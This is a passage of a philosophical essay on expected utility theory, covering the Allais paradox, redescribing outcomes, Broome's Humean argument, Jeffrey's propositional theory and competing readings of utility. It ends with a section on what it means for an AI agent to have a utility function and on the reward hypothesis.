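which is compatible with the other choice. Suppose that *u*(0) = 0, *u*(1) = 0.8 and *u*(5) = 1. The 10% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.10 and the 11% chance of $1 million has 0.088, so you go for the $5 million. You also take the sure million, provided that *u*(0\*) is below −1.2. That is a lot of disappointment, since it exceeds the whole difference between nothing and $5 million. If *u*(1) is 0.9 instead, anything below −0.1 is enough.

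Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescribing the outcomes saves the independence axiom only trivially. The axiom then no longer connects the two choices, so it allows Allais's answers without explaining them.

It is better to measure *u*(0\*) from other choices. Suppose you find a 10% chance of $5 million exactly as good as a 12.5% chance of $1 million, which gives *u*(1) = 0.8. Suppose also that you would give up a sure million only for a more than 95% chance of $5 million. Then 0.8 = 0.95 + 0.05*u*(0\*), so *u*(0\*) = −3. These two answers imply both of Allais's choices, but only if missing a sure million is equally bad in every gamble, and people may not feel that way.

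Regret, for example, wouldn't justify treating "nothing" as a different outcome in each choice if people compared their options ball by ball. In both choices, if ball 11 comes up, someone who gambled on the $5 million gets nothing where the other option would have paid $1 million. Disappointment justifies the distinction better, because it depends on what else the same gamble could have paid. The gamble in the first choice pays $1.39 million on average, while the 10% chance of $5 million in the second pays $0.5 million, so getting nothing is a bigger letdown in the first. But winning $1 million instead of $5 million can be disappointing too, so we then need a separate outcome for each degree of disappointment.

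Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think it would be "utterly unpractical" to build a theory on such outcomes. They prefer to leave the outcomes as sums of money and change the rule for evaluating lotteries. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of expected utility and restrict which utility functions are allowed. Both approaches require specifying how disappointment depends on the lottery. But the choice between them affects what *u* is about, because on Schwarz's approach a sum of money has no utility apart from the feelings that come with it.

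Mongin and Baccelli also object that the feelings don't make sense if the draw has two stages. In both choices, the riskier option is equivalent to one that gives an 11% chance of playing a second lottery, which pays $5 million ten times out of eleven and otherwise nothing. Someone who reaches the second lottery and loses has missed $5 million in either case, so they see no reason for her to mind more in one case than in the other. But someone who turned down a guaranteed $1 million can surely still remember doing so, which could be a reason to mind more.

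### Maurice's holidays

The same move can protect transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses at length an example of Broome's in which a man called Maurice has preferences that seem circular. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering.

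Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, not three:

home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering).

This ranking has no circle in it, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it.

Some cases of this kind are hard to dispute. In Sen's example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. Tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different outcome from the one she had agreed to. Broome argues more generally that a fully described option can't become better or worse merely because we compare it with something else. If the alternatives do affect it, as they affect how Maurice looks, the description should include the effect.

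### When any description is allowed

The problem is that we can remove any circle of preferences this way. If we always include the rejected alternative in the outcome, "Rome when home was the alternative" and "Rome when mountaineering was the alternative" are different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two choices, as Rome did in Maurice's original ranking, so no pattern of choices between pairs can violate it. Someone who pays to go round in a circle of trades is then as consistent as anyone else, and some utility function fits whatever she does.

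Decision theorists noticed this problem long before philosophers named it. Raiffa complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote in 1975 that the theory becomes empty "from both descriptive and normative standpoints" unless we constrain how we interpret consequences.

Tversky and Kahneman later gave an example where redescribing the outcomes seems plainly illegitimate. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the sure programme is described as one in which "400 people will die", and the other as having a one-third chance that nobody will die, most people prefer the risky one. The programmes are the same in both versions. One could make these preferences consistent by counting "200 saved"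 and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but then one could never say that wording had misled anyone.

### Broome's rule and the Humean

Broome argues that two outcomes are different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A change in how a programme is worded doesn't make this rational, so people whose preferences change with the wording are inconsistent. Maurice's case depends on whether avoiding looking like a coward is a good reason to go mountaineering. If it is, he has four outcomes and his preferences don't violate transitivity, but otherwise he has only three and they do.

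Similarly, the Allais choices can satisfy independence if it is rational to prefer simply winning nothing to winning nothing after turning down a million. Disappointment might justify this preference, since everyone has a reason to avoid unpleasant feelings. But someone who feels no disappointment and still chooses as Allais recommends would need another reason to treat the two outcomes as different.

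Broome considers a second way to prevent the problem, which is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes unless there is a reason for a preference. If cowardice is no reason, Maurice must be indifferent between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering. His ranking of the four outcomes breaks this requirement because it puts one of these at the top and the other at the bottom. If he were indifferent between them, his three choices would form a circle again.

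On both versions, we can't tell whether choices like Maurice's are rational until we know which preferences are reasonable. Broome argues that this refutes a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational. The name comes from David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or wanting an end while preferring the worse means to it for no further reason.

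Moderate Humeanism is close to the usual attitude of decision theorists, who want to use their axioms to test whether preferences are consistent without judging what people want. Broome argues that if the moderate Humean allows every distinction between outcomes, transitivity no longer restricts the choices people can make. If she wants transitivity to restrict them, she has to say that certain preferences, such as Maurice's between the two ways of staying at home, are irrational in themselves. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

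Mamou replies that decision theory begins only after someone has described the problem. Maurice's preferences are irrational if the description has three outcomes but rational if it has four. On this view, the moderate Humean leaves the choice of description to a separate theory of representation. This is accurate about how textbooks proceed, but it mostly postpones the question, because the separate theory must still specify when a difference between outcomes counts. Mamou acknowledges that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there.

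### Dreier's reply

The philosopher James Dreier offered the moderate Humean a better solution in 1996. We can ask Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turns down when he stays at home. If he does, he has four outcomes and his preferences are consistent, even if his fear of looking like a coward is silly. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed but doesn't care which alternative he turns down, they are irrational. Outcomes are different if the person actually prefers one to the other, whether or not that preference is reasonable.

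This seems to answer the charge of emptiness. We can always invent an extra preference that would make circular choices consistent, but the person making them may not have it. On Dreier's view, people are therefore still irrational if they make circular choices and don't care about the details that would excuse them, although no single preference is irrational on its own. People are also irrational on this view if they prefer one programme to another only because of its wording but don't care about the wording once they see that the programmes are the same.

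Dreier tests Maurice's preferences by asking whether he would prefer staying at home, when he could have gone to Rome, to going mountaineering. Mamou argues that this test can give the wrong result. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, with skiing in place of mountaineering, but for different reasons. She likes skiing better than staying at home, and Rome better than skiing, but visiting Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she always prefers skiing to staying at home, even though her preferences make sense.

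This is a good objection to using the same test for everybody, but it doesn't refute Dreier's idea. For Mauricette, the relevant outcomes are Rome instead of mountaineering and Rome instead of home, and she prefers the first. Mamou complains that people would have to consider many artificial comparisons to establish that they are rational. That makes it harder to find out whether someone is consistent, but it doesn't affect whether she is.

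A more serious problem is finding evidence of which outcomes a chooser has in mind. Baccelli and Mongin accept that questions like Dreier's can work in simple cases, but doubt that one can usefully ask an Allais chooser whether she distinguishes two ways of getting nothing. Even if she reports that she feared regret, we still wouldn't know which outcomes she had in mind, and no choice she could make would settle it directly. So Dreier has to concede part of Broome's conclusion, that we can never prove from a list of someone's choices that she violates transitivity unless we also know what she cares about.

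### Lotteries that nobody could offer

Detailed outcomes face a further difficulty, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over them. One such lottery is a coin toss between getting nothing after turning down a sure million and getting nothing without having turned it down. But whether you turned down the million is already settled when you toss the coin, so the coin can't determine it. Similarly, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between just two outcomes, going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering.

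Ordinary outcomes cause a milder version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Savage's theory, which replaces lotteries with acts that assign an outcome to each state of the world. The theory requires you to rank all such acts, including one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Broome points out that a theory of this kind may also require you to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. You can imagine that if you suspend the laws of nature, but it is harder to imagine an offer that contradicts the description of what it offers.

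One answer is to let outcomes be complete possible worlds, which Broome considers plausible candidates. Maurice can then compare a world in which he turns down Rome with a world in which he turns down the mountains, without supposing that anyone offers him the choice. He can also consider a prospect in which each world has an even chance of being actual.

But this answer doesn't work on every account of preference. In the introduction to *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome adopts a definition common in economics, on which you prefer one thing to another if you would choose it given the choice. On that definition, it is hard to see what it could mean to prefer one of two alternatives that could never be offered in the same choice. Maurice's comparison of worlds makes more sense as a judgment about which is more desirable or, in Broome's own use of the theorem, which would be better for him.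 The more an outcome includes about how it came about, the less we can learn about its utility from choices alone.

### Propositions instead of outcomes

Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision avoids impossible lotteries altogether. In this theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, people rank propositions, such as "I go swimming with friends". This one can be true in two ways, since I might or might not get cramp. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two ways in which *A* can be true, the utility of *A* is

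*U*(*A*) = *P*(*A*₁ | *A*)*U*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂ | *A*)*U*(*A*₂),

where *P*(*A*₁ | *A*) is the probability of *A*₁ given *A*. These are probabilities the agent already has, so nobody needs to imagine a coin that gives people cramp. In Bolker's version every proposition divides further in this way, and there are no final outcomes from which to begin.

The theory also replaces independence with a much weaker axiom, *averaging*. If you prefer *A* to *B* and they can't both be true, then "*A* or *B*" must rank between them. Someone who makes the Allais choices can satisfy averaging, because "I take the gamble and get nothing" and "I take the 10% chance of $5 million and get nothing" are different propositions and may have different utilities.

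This also gives staying at home a single place in Maurice's ranking, but Mamou points out that Maurice isn't considering the proposition "I stay at home" when he makes his choices. With his earlier utilities, staying at home is worth 3 if it doesn't look cowardly and 0 if it does. If he thinks the two are equally likely, "I stay at home" has a utility of 1.5, between mountaineering at 1 and Rome at 2. But when the alternative is mountaineering, he knows that staying at home would look cowardly, so he gives it 0.

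Jeffrey's framework therefore removes the question of which outcomes are different, because any two different propositions count as different outcomes. It leaves open Broome's other question, whether rationality ever requires someone to be indifferent between two propositions. The averaging axiom does not require this indifference of Maurice.

Jeffrey's theory also has a cost for anyone who wants utility to be cardinal. Suppose a supporter thinks her team is equally likely to lose, draw or win, and gives these results utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A different pair of functions represents her preferences equally well:

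| | Team loses | Team draws | Team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Alternative probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Alternative utility | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |

For example, "the team loses or wins" is as good as "the team draws" on both scales, because ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 4/3 = 1. Both scales also rank every other combination of results in the same way. But the step from a draw to a win is as large as the step from a loss to a draw on one scale, and only a third as large on the other. Under Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, she would have to rank a draw against a lottery with given probabilities of a win and a loss, and her answer would exclude one of the scales. Jeffrey wanted to avoid artificial gambles of this kind.

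Mongin and Baccelli describe two remedies. One is to assume that utility has no upper or lower limit, which they consider artificial. The other, which the philosopher James M. Joyce worked out in 1999, is to start with two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what she thinks more likely. This makes utility cardinal again, but her preferences alone no longer determine it.

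## Whether utility is a mental quantity or only a description of preferences

In Joyce's version of Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences alone don't determine her utilities. Some theorists would reply that her utilities are only a description of her preferences. Others think her utilities measure how much she wants things, and that her preferences are evidence of this.

These views differ on whether utility can explain a choice. Someone who took a taxi might say she wanted to be on time more than to save money. If her utilities only record that she took the taxi, they can't explain why she took it.

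### Three readings of utility

*Behaviourists* connect utility only with choice. Their view goes back to Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of demand on what consumers buy, an approach now called revealed preference theory. Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021) describes a later defence by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. On their account, you prefer *x* to *y* if and only if you would choose *x* over *y* given the opportunity, and "utility maximization" is just another term for choice. The economist Ken Binmore takes a similar view in *Rational Decisions* (2008), where he calls it a fallacy to say that people choose an option because its utility is higher.

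The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks preferences are states of mind, which he calls total comparative evaluations. A person who prefers *x* to *y* has ranked them by everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments. This ranking and her beliefs together produce her choice, and utility summarizes the ranking in numbers. Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List argued in 2016 that preferences and beliefs are real because our best theories of decision-making are committed to their existence.

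*Realists* about utility think that it measures how strongly a person desires each outcome. The philosopher Frank Ramsey can be read as a realist. In 1926 he worked out how to derive both a person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, he first looked for a proposition that the person doesn't care about and considers as likely as not, such as that the number of stars is even. Her preferences among bets on this proposition showed him which outcomes were halfway in utility between others, and this gave him her utilities. He then used the utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose a bet gives her an outcome with utility 1 if it rains and an outcome with utility 0 if it doesn't. If she finds the bet as good as an outcome with utility 0.3, she must consider rain 30% likely.

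Ramsey's method might measure how much people want things, or it might define what it means to want something to a certain degree. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, his theorem remains poorly understood partly because decision theorists seldom distinguish measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about rational beliefs and desires.

The philosopher David Lewis gave realists a way to say what they are measuring. On his *functionalist* view, a person's beliefs and desires are the states that best fit the role common sense gives them. That role includes causing her behaviour and responding to what she sees and hears. Her choices are therefore important evidence of what she wants, but not the only evidence.

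### Explaining a choice by its utility

A behaviourist who says that someone took tea instead of coffee because tea has more utility for her means only that she was disposed to take tea. This is like saying that sugar dissolved because it is soluble. The explanation still has some content, because it implies that she would choose tea again in similar circumstances. The philosopher Francesco Guala, whose view Moscati reports, defends explaining choices by such dispositions. He argues that knowing which circumstances lead to which choices is informative even if we don't know the mechanism, which differs between a person, a committee and a jellyfish.

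Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method seems circular in another way. To find a person's utilities, we assume that she maximizes expected utility, and then we discover that she does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that nothing is wrong with using the rule backwards to infer utilities from preferences, because whenever we measure something we can't observe directly, we assume a connection between it and something we can observe. The method can also fail, for example if her preferences violate continuity.

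When a behaviourist says that someone maximizes expected utility, he means only that her choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. We can use the utilities inferred from some of her choices to predict others, but those utilities are not a further cause of any choice she makes.

Hausman and other critics object that choices don't even reveal preferences unless we also know what the person believes. If you take an apple instead of a banana because you think the banana is made of wax, you may still prefer real bananas. Offering someone a choice can also change her beliefs. Suppose we want to compare your desire for peace in Syria with your desire to be able to play the piano, so we offer you peace for certain or a lottery between the two. You would learn from the offer that you can have at least one of them, which you probably didn't believe before. In game theory, players also have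 preferences among results they could never choose, because the results depend on what other players do.

If preferences are mental states, they can explain choices, but on Hausman's view utilities add nothing to the explanation. They describe the preference that explains the choice, as Luce and Raiffa said in their list of fallacies about utility. A realist can go further and say that someone prefers a lottery because she wants the prize very much and thinks her chances are good.

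The realist then has to say what makes it true that someone wants one thing twice as much as another, with a third thing as the zero point. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that nobody has numbers in her head, so the numbers must stand for something that isn't numerical. Choice is a natural candidate for what they stand for. If I got up from a sense of duty, it makes little sense to say my desire to stay in bed was stronger, unless something else explains why I got up.

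But a realist who relies on choice alone may end up with the behaviourist's notion of utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. One could say that these people enjoy a saving more when it is a larger share of the price. But if we keep adding to utility in this way, it will include every impulse and habit that we normally think interferes with getting what we want. Utility is then only what remains of preference when we leave out belief, and it is no longer interesting to claim that people maximize it.

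### Describing people and advising them

Perhaps the right interpretation depends on how we use the theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they only represent preferences. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one to tell them how to choose.

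The first half of this is plausible, since a description of someone's decisions should include what moved her. The second half is more surprising, because advice usually appeals to what people want, but the woman whose midpoint is $40 in strength of preference and $30 in lotteries illustrates the reason for it. If utility is strength of desire, hers is *v*, and the axioms give her no reason to maximize the expected value of *v*. They support only the advice to rank lotteries consistently, which she follows by maximizing the expected value of *u*. So if the case for expected utility rests on the axioms, it recommends maximizing a quantity that we define from preferences.

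Meacham and Weisberg think that defining utility in terms of preferences makes the advice to maximize expected utility worthless. If having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, then everyone who has one already maximizes expected utility, and the advice doesn't apply to anyone else. A behaviourist can avoid this problem by restating the advice as "make your preferences satisfy the axioms", which isn't trivial because people often violate them.

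Another objection is that consistency isn't enough to guide anyone. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes the argument that a theory based on revealed preference can't restrict what people choose in new situations. Someone who has never compared two options can adopt either preference between them. But the axioms connect new options with old ones, so Fishburn's manager, for example, could choose between two complicated plans by relying on simpler comparisons. The objection still applies when she isn't sure of those comparisons either, because the axioms don't determine which preference to give up.

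Some philosophers also defend the behaviourist reading for describing people. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should interpret preference in terms of behaviour. In another article, which Moscati discusses, Thoma allows one exception, which is that the theorist must describe the options as the person thinks of them. Otherwise the theory can treat the person's psychology as a black box, and so avoid claims about mental processes that we know little about. The exception is necessary because we couldn't tell whether Maurice's holiday choices were inconsistent without knowing what he cared about. But finding out how Maurice thinks of staying at home already means learning something about his psychology.

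### The argument from alternative representations

The realist faces an objection of his own. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit expected utility theory also fit other theories, in which people's degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability. One can make the same argument about utility:

1. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, they maximize the expected value of some utility function.
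2. The same preferences also maximize something else, calculated by another rule or from other functions.
3. Some of these alternatives describe a person with different beliefs or desires.
4. Her preferences fit all the descriptions equally well, so they don't show which one is true of her.
5. Therefore the theorem doesn't show that she has the utilities it yields.

The first premise is the theorem. To illustrate the second, suppose someone has to decide whether to take an umbrella without being told the probability of rain. The first three rows of the table give one description of her, and the last three give another, constructed by a method in the draft philosophy paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*.

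| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Utility with the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Utility without it | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Alternative utility with the umbrella | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Alternative utility without it | 0 | 1.75 |

On both descriptions, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 and leaving it has 0.7, so she leaves it. Each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility is also the same on both, so no bet on the weather will distinguish them. But the first describes a woman who thinks rain is unlikely and minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella on a dry day (0.6 against 0.4). The second describes a woman who expects rain but minds getting wet less than half as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day (0.3 against 0.7).

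Zynda's own alternative keeps the same utilities but multiplies each probability in the first description by 9 and adds 1, so the agent's degrees of belief are 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain. The new rule subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility. Taking the umbrella then has a value of 2.7 × 0.6 + 6.3 × 0.6 = 5.4, and leaving it has a value of 6.3 × 1 = 6.3. Both values are nine times the originals, so the ranking is the same.

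A realist can reply that this alternative only changes the notation, so it doesn't support the third premise. For example, we normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, so 2 metres and 3 metres make 5. We could also call these lengths 10² and 10³ and multiply them to get 10⁵, but this wouldn't mean that rods have two kinds of length. According to *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Zynda's alternative is like this, because it converts every degree of belief in the same way and adjusts the rule to match. The second description in the table is different because it replaces the single utility of 0.6 with 0.3 in the rain and 1.05 on a dry day, and no conversion of the scale can do that.

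The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, which excludes the second description of the woman with the umbrella. But we can still change the utilities and the rule together, as Arrow did when he squared the utilities. The woman with the two midpoints maximizes the expected value of *u*, and also the expected value of *v*^0.76. By the standard for lengths, these descriptions are equivalent. They conflict only if we add that equal differences on the scale are equal differences in desire, because the sum halfway between $0 and $100 is different on *u* and *v*. A realist wants to add this assumption, but he can't determine from her ranking of lotteries which scale it applies to.

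Zynda proposed treating only what all the representations have in common as real. On this view, a person may think *A* more likely than *B*, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it. Meacham and Weisberg find this too restrictive. You would hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. How much more likely you consider one thing than another seems to explain the difference. If we treated desires as Zynda treats beliefs, we would also lose the natural explanation of why people agonize over only some choices, which is that they want those options about equally.

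### From representation to advice

The argument also affects the usual case for maximizing expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents that case with an explicit premise that the function in the theorem is the agent's "true utility function". Meacham and Weisberg call a premise of this kind Representation Accuracy. Without this premise, the axioms require only that someone's preferences look like those of a person who maximizes expected utility.

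One of their examples is a man called Jones, who has a glass of old malt whisky in front of him. Given his beliefs, drinking it would best satisfy his desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy all the axioms, since a puritan who hates whisky could have the same ones. The theorem therefore assigns him the puritan's utilities, and according to these he is right to pour the whisky away.

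In another example, Sherlock Holmes receives a blow to the head that gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers and follows a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities. As Meacham and Weisberg put it, "Representation is one thing, reality is another". (A cash machine may behave like a tireless bank clerk, they add, but it isn't one.)

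A functionalist may doubt that Holmes could be in this state, because a desire that doesn't affect what he prefers or does hardly counts as a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about the mind, which doesn't follow from the theorem. They are right about the theorem, but the assumption isn't arbitrary, since we rely on something like it whenever we infer from a person's behaviour that she wants something.

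One objection to Representation Accuracy is a dilemma. If it is a claim about human psychology, nobody has evidence for it, since real people don't satisfy all the axioms. If it is true by definition, the conclusion that we should maximize expected utility becomes trivial. The realist has to treat it as a psychological claim and find the evidence.

### Choosing between the representations

He might first appeal to simplicity, since scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the same observations. The first description of the woman with the umbrella is simpler because it gives each outcome one utility, while the second gives the same outcome different utilities in different weather. Simplicity is less helpful in choosing between *u* and *v*, because *u* makes the rule for lotteries simpler and *v* makes the account of her strength of preference simpler.

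Dietrich and List argue instead from the role of mental states in explanation. We believe in electrons because our best physics includes them, and they think we should believe in preferences and beliefs for the same reason. Moscati objects that this treats things as real merely because a theory mentions them. He also doubts that there is one best theory, since some psychologists and economists explain decisions by simple rules of thumb, without preferences.

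Even if we ignore rules of thumb, the best theory of how people choose may not use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility. Meacham and Weisberg report that prospect theory and several of its relatives predict choices better than expected utility theory does. A functionalist who follows the evidence should identify degrees of desire with the utilities in one of those theories. This fits the experiment in Cachan, where prospect theory's utility agreed with strength of preference.

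The most promising way to choose between representations is to use evidence other than preferences. We can ask the woman without an umbrella whether she expects rain, and see whether she is surprised when it comes. Beliefs and desires are connected with fear, anger and memory as well as with choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. Meacham and Weisberg use this example to deny that preferences have a special role in settling what we believe and want. Their point also helps the realist, because it gives him other ways to find out what people believe and want, but he must then accept that the evidence may favour a scale other than the one in the theorem.

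### Wedgwood's challenge to preferences

All these arguments take preferences for granted. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood asks what state of mind a preference could be if rational preferences have to satisfy the axioms. He criticizes the view, which he calls neo-Humean, that a rational choice maximizes expected utility and that utility measures the person's preferences.

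His first objection is to completeness. Even two outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, so the axioms require infinitely many preferences. A human mind has finite resources and probably can't have them all, and rationality can't require the impossible. The usual response is to require only that a person could extend her preferences to all lotteries without violating the other axioms. There may be many ways to extend them, each with its own utility function, so we get a set of functions instead of one. She prefers *A* to *B* if every function in the set gives *A* the higher number, and an option is rational if at least one function ranks it at the top.

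The other axioms still have to hold for the preferences she has, and Wedgwood argues that this depends on what "prefer" means. He considers three meanings.

Likings often conflict, because each concerns only some aspects of an option, and this is a problem for the idea that preferring is *liking more*. You may like the idea of reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* because it would be illuminating, and dislike it because the book is so long. These mixed feelings are not irrational, but they don't give a single ranking of reading the book and not reading it.

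The preferences that utility describes might be choices. Suppose someone can't decide between a post in the army and one in the church, and would accept either. If the army also offers a second post, identical except that it pays $500 more, she will rule out the first army post but not the church. So she now chooses the church over the first army post, although she had no preference between them before. A utility function, or a set of them, can't rank the same two options differently because a third has been added.

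This argument is weaker than it looks. She rules out the first army post because the second one is better, and the church has nothing to do with it. We could avoid the problem by defining her preference between two options as what she would choose if only those two were available. Wedgwood rejects such definitions because he thinks the demands of rationality apply to actual states of mind and not to dispositions, but a behaviourist has no reason to agree.

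Finally, preferring *A* to *B* might be judging that *A* is better. But suppose you are 51% confident that *A* is better by one unit of goodness, and 49% confident that *B* is better by 100 units. You think *A* is probably better, but you should choose *B*. We could instead define preferring *A* as expecting more goodness from *A* on average. Preferences would then satisfy transitivity and independence automatically, but Wedgwood thinks that preference and utility would be unnecessary, because expected goodness would guide the choice directly.

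Utility would be redundant only if people had to be risk-neutral about goodness, as in Bernoulli's hypothesis. Wedgwood himself says it seems permissible to be risk-averse about any kind of goodness we can define before we have a theory of rational choice. He proposes that rational intentions maximize expected "choiceworthiness". If choiceworthiness is whatever quantity a rational person averages over possible outcomes, it is hard to distinguish from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility.

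### People who satisfy the axioms only roughly

Real people violate the axioms, so each reading has to account for people who come close to satisfying them. A behaviourist has to say that such a person has no utility function, just as a slightly egg-shaped table has no radius. He can still use an approximate function to predict what she will do. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that an approximation is interesting only if no equally simple theory does better, and they think prospect theory is an equally simple theory that does better. If completeness is the only axiom her preferences violate, a behaviourist can describe them exactly with a set of utility functions.

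On Hausman's reading, a person has preferences whether or not any number summarizes them. Her choices may also be less consistent than her preferences, since people make mistakes when they are tired or inattentive. Someone who orders the wrong dish from a menu in a foreign language hasn't changed her ranking of the dishes. Gul and Pesendorfer can't easily say this, because they define a person's preferences by what she would choose.

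A realist can say that a person has definite degrees of desire even if her preferences violate the axioms. But the realist can't then use the theorem to measure them, and needs introspection, emotions or a better theory of choice instead. Some realists try to keep the theorem by saying that her utilities are the ones it would assign if her preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that her preferences could be changed to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and that there is no evidence about which is right. For example, someone who makes both of Allais's choices could become consistent by giving up either of them. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, then the utility of $1 million is above about 0.91 if she keeps choosing the sure million, and below that if she keeps choosing the 10% chance of $5 million.

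## What it means for an AI agent to have a utility function

We have to infer a person's utilities from what she prefers, does or tells us. With an AI system, reading the code may not be enough to identify "the AI's utility function", because people use that phrase for three different things, which may all differ in the same system.

A *designed* utility function is one that programmers write and the system uses in its calculations. A traditional backgammon program, for example, counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, averages over the possible rolls of the dice, and plays the move with the highest average. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes a method of this kind as justified by expected utility theory.

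In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a *reward* after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that selects an action for every *history*, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far.

An observer can also *attribute* a utility function to a system because the function represents its behaviour.

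Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns attributed utility functions. It derives them from an agent's ranking of lotteries, regardless of the agent's code or training. A program that looks up every backgammon move in a huge table could have the same attributed function as one that calculates its moves, even though nobody designed a utility function for it.

A scoring function built into an agent need not be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A program might score every outcome and pick the option whose worst possible outcome scores highest. It prefers 2 points to 1 and 1 point to 0, but it takes a sure 1 point over any gamble between 2 and 0, however small the chance of 0. This violates the continuity axiom, so neither the program's scores nor any other function can represent its preferences by expected value.

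### When utilities become sums of rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. Whether this is true depends on which preferences count as goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked out axioms the hypothesis requires, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) later did the same.

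Outcomes here are whole histories. If a ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the original axioms, every history has a utility. Bowling and colleagues note that we can always convert these utilities into rewards by rewarding each step with the amount it adds to the history's utility. The rewards then sum to the utility of the whole history, if the empty history has utility 0.

The reward for a step may depend on everything before it. Suppose a robot fetches things for someone who is going out. A right shoe is worth 1 if the robot has already brought the left one and 0 otherwise, while a hat is always worth 0.3. Engineers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, but the reward for the right shoe also depends on what the robot did earlier.

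One axiom that helps is *memorylessness*: the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures. The shoe robot's preferences violate it, because the right shoe beats the hat only after the left shoe. If the axiom holds, putting a step *t* in front of every future *L* leaves the ranking of futures unchanged. So *u*(*L*) and *u*(*t* followed by *L*) are both linear functions that represent one ranking, and by the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

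*u*(*t* followed by *L*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*L*),

where *m*(*t*) is positive. Each step therefore has a reward *r* and a multiplier *m* for everything that comes later.

Suppose a robot photographing a wedding scratches its lens, making every later picture worth half as much. The robot still ranks its remaining plans as before, so its preferences are memoryless, but the multiplier for the scratch is ½. A plain sum of rewards can't represent this unless the description of the robot's situation includes the scratch.

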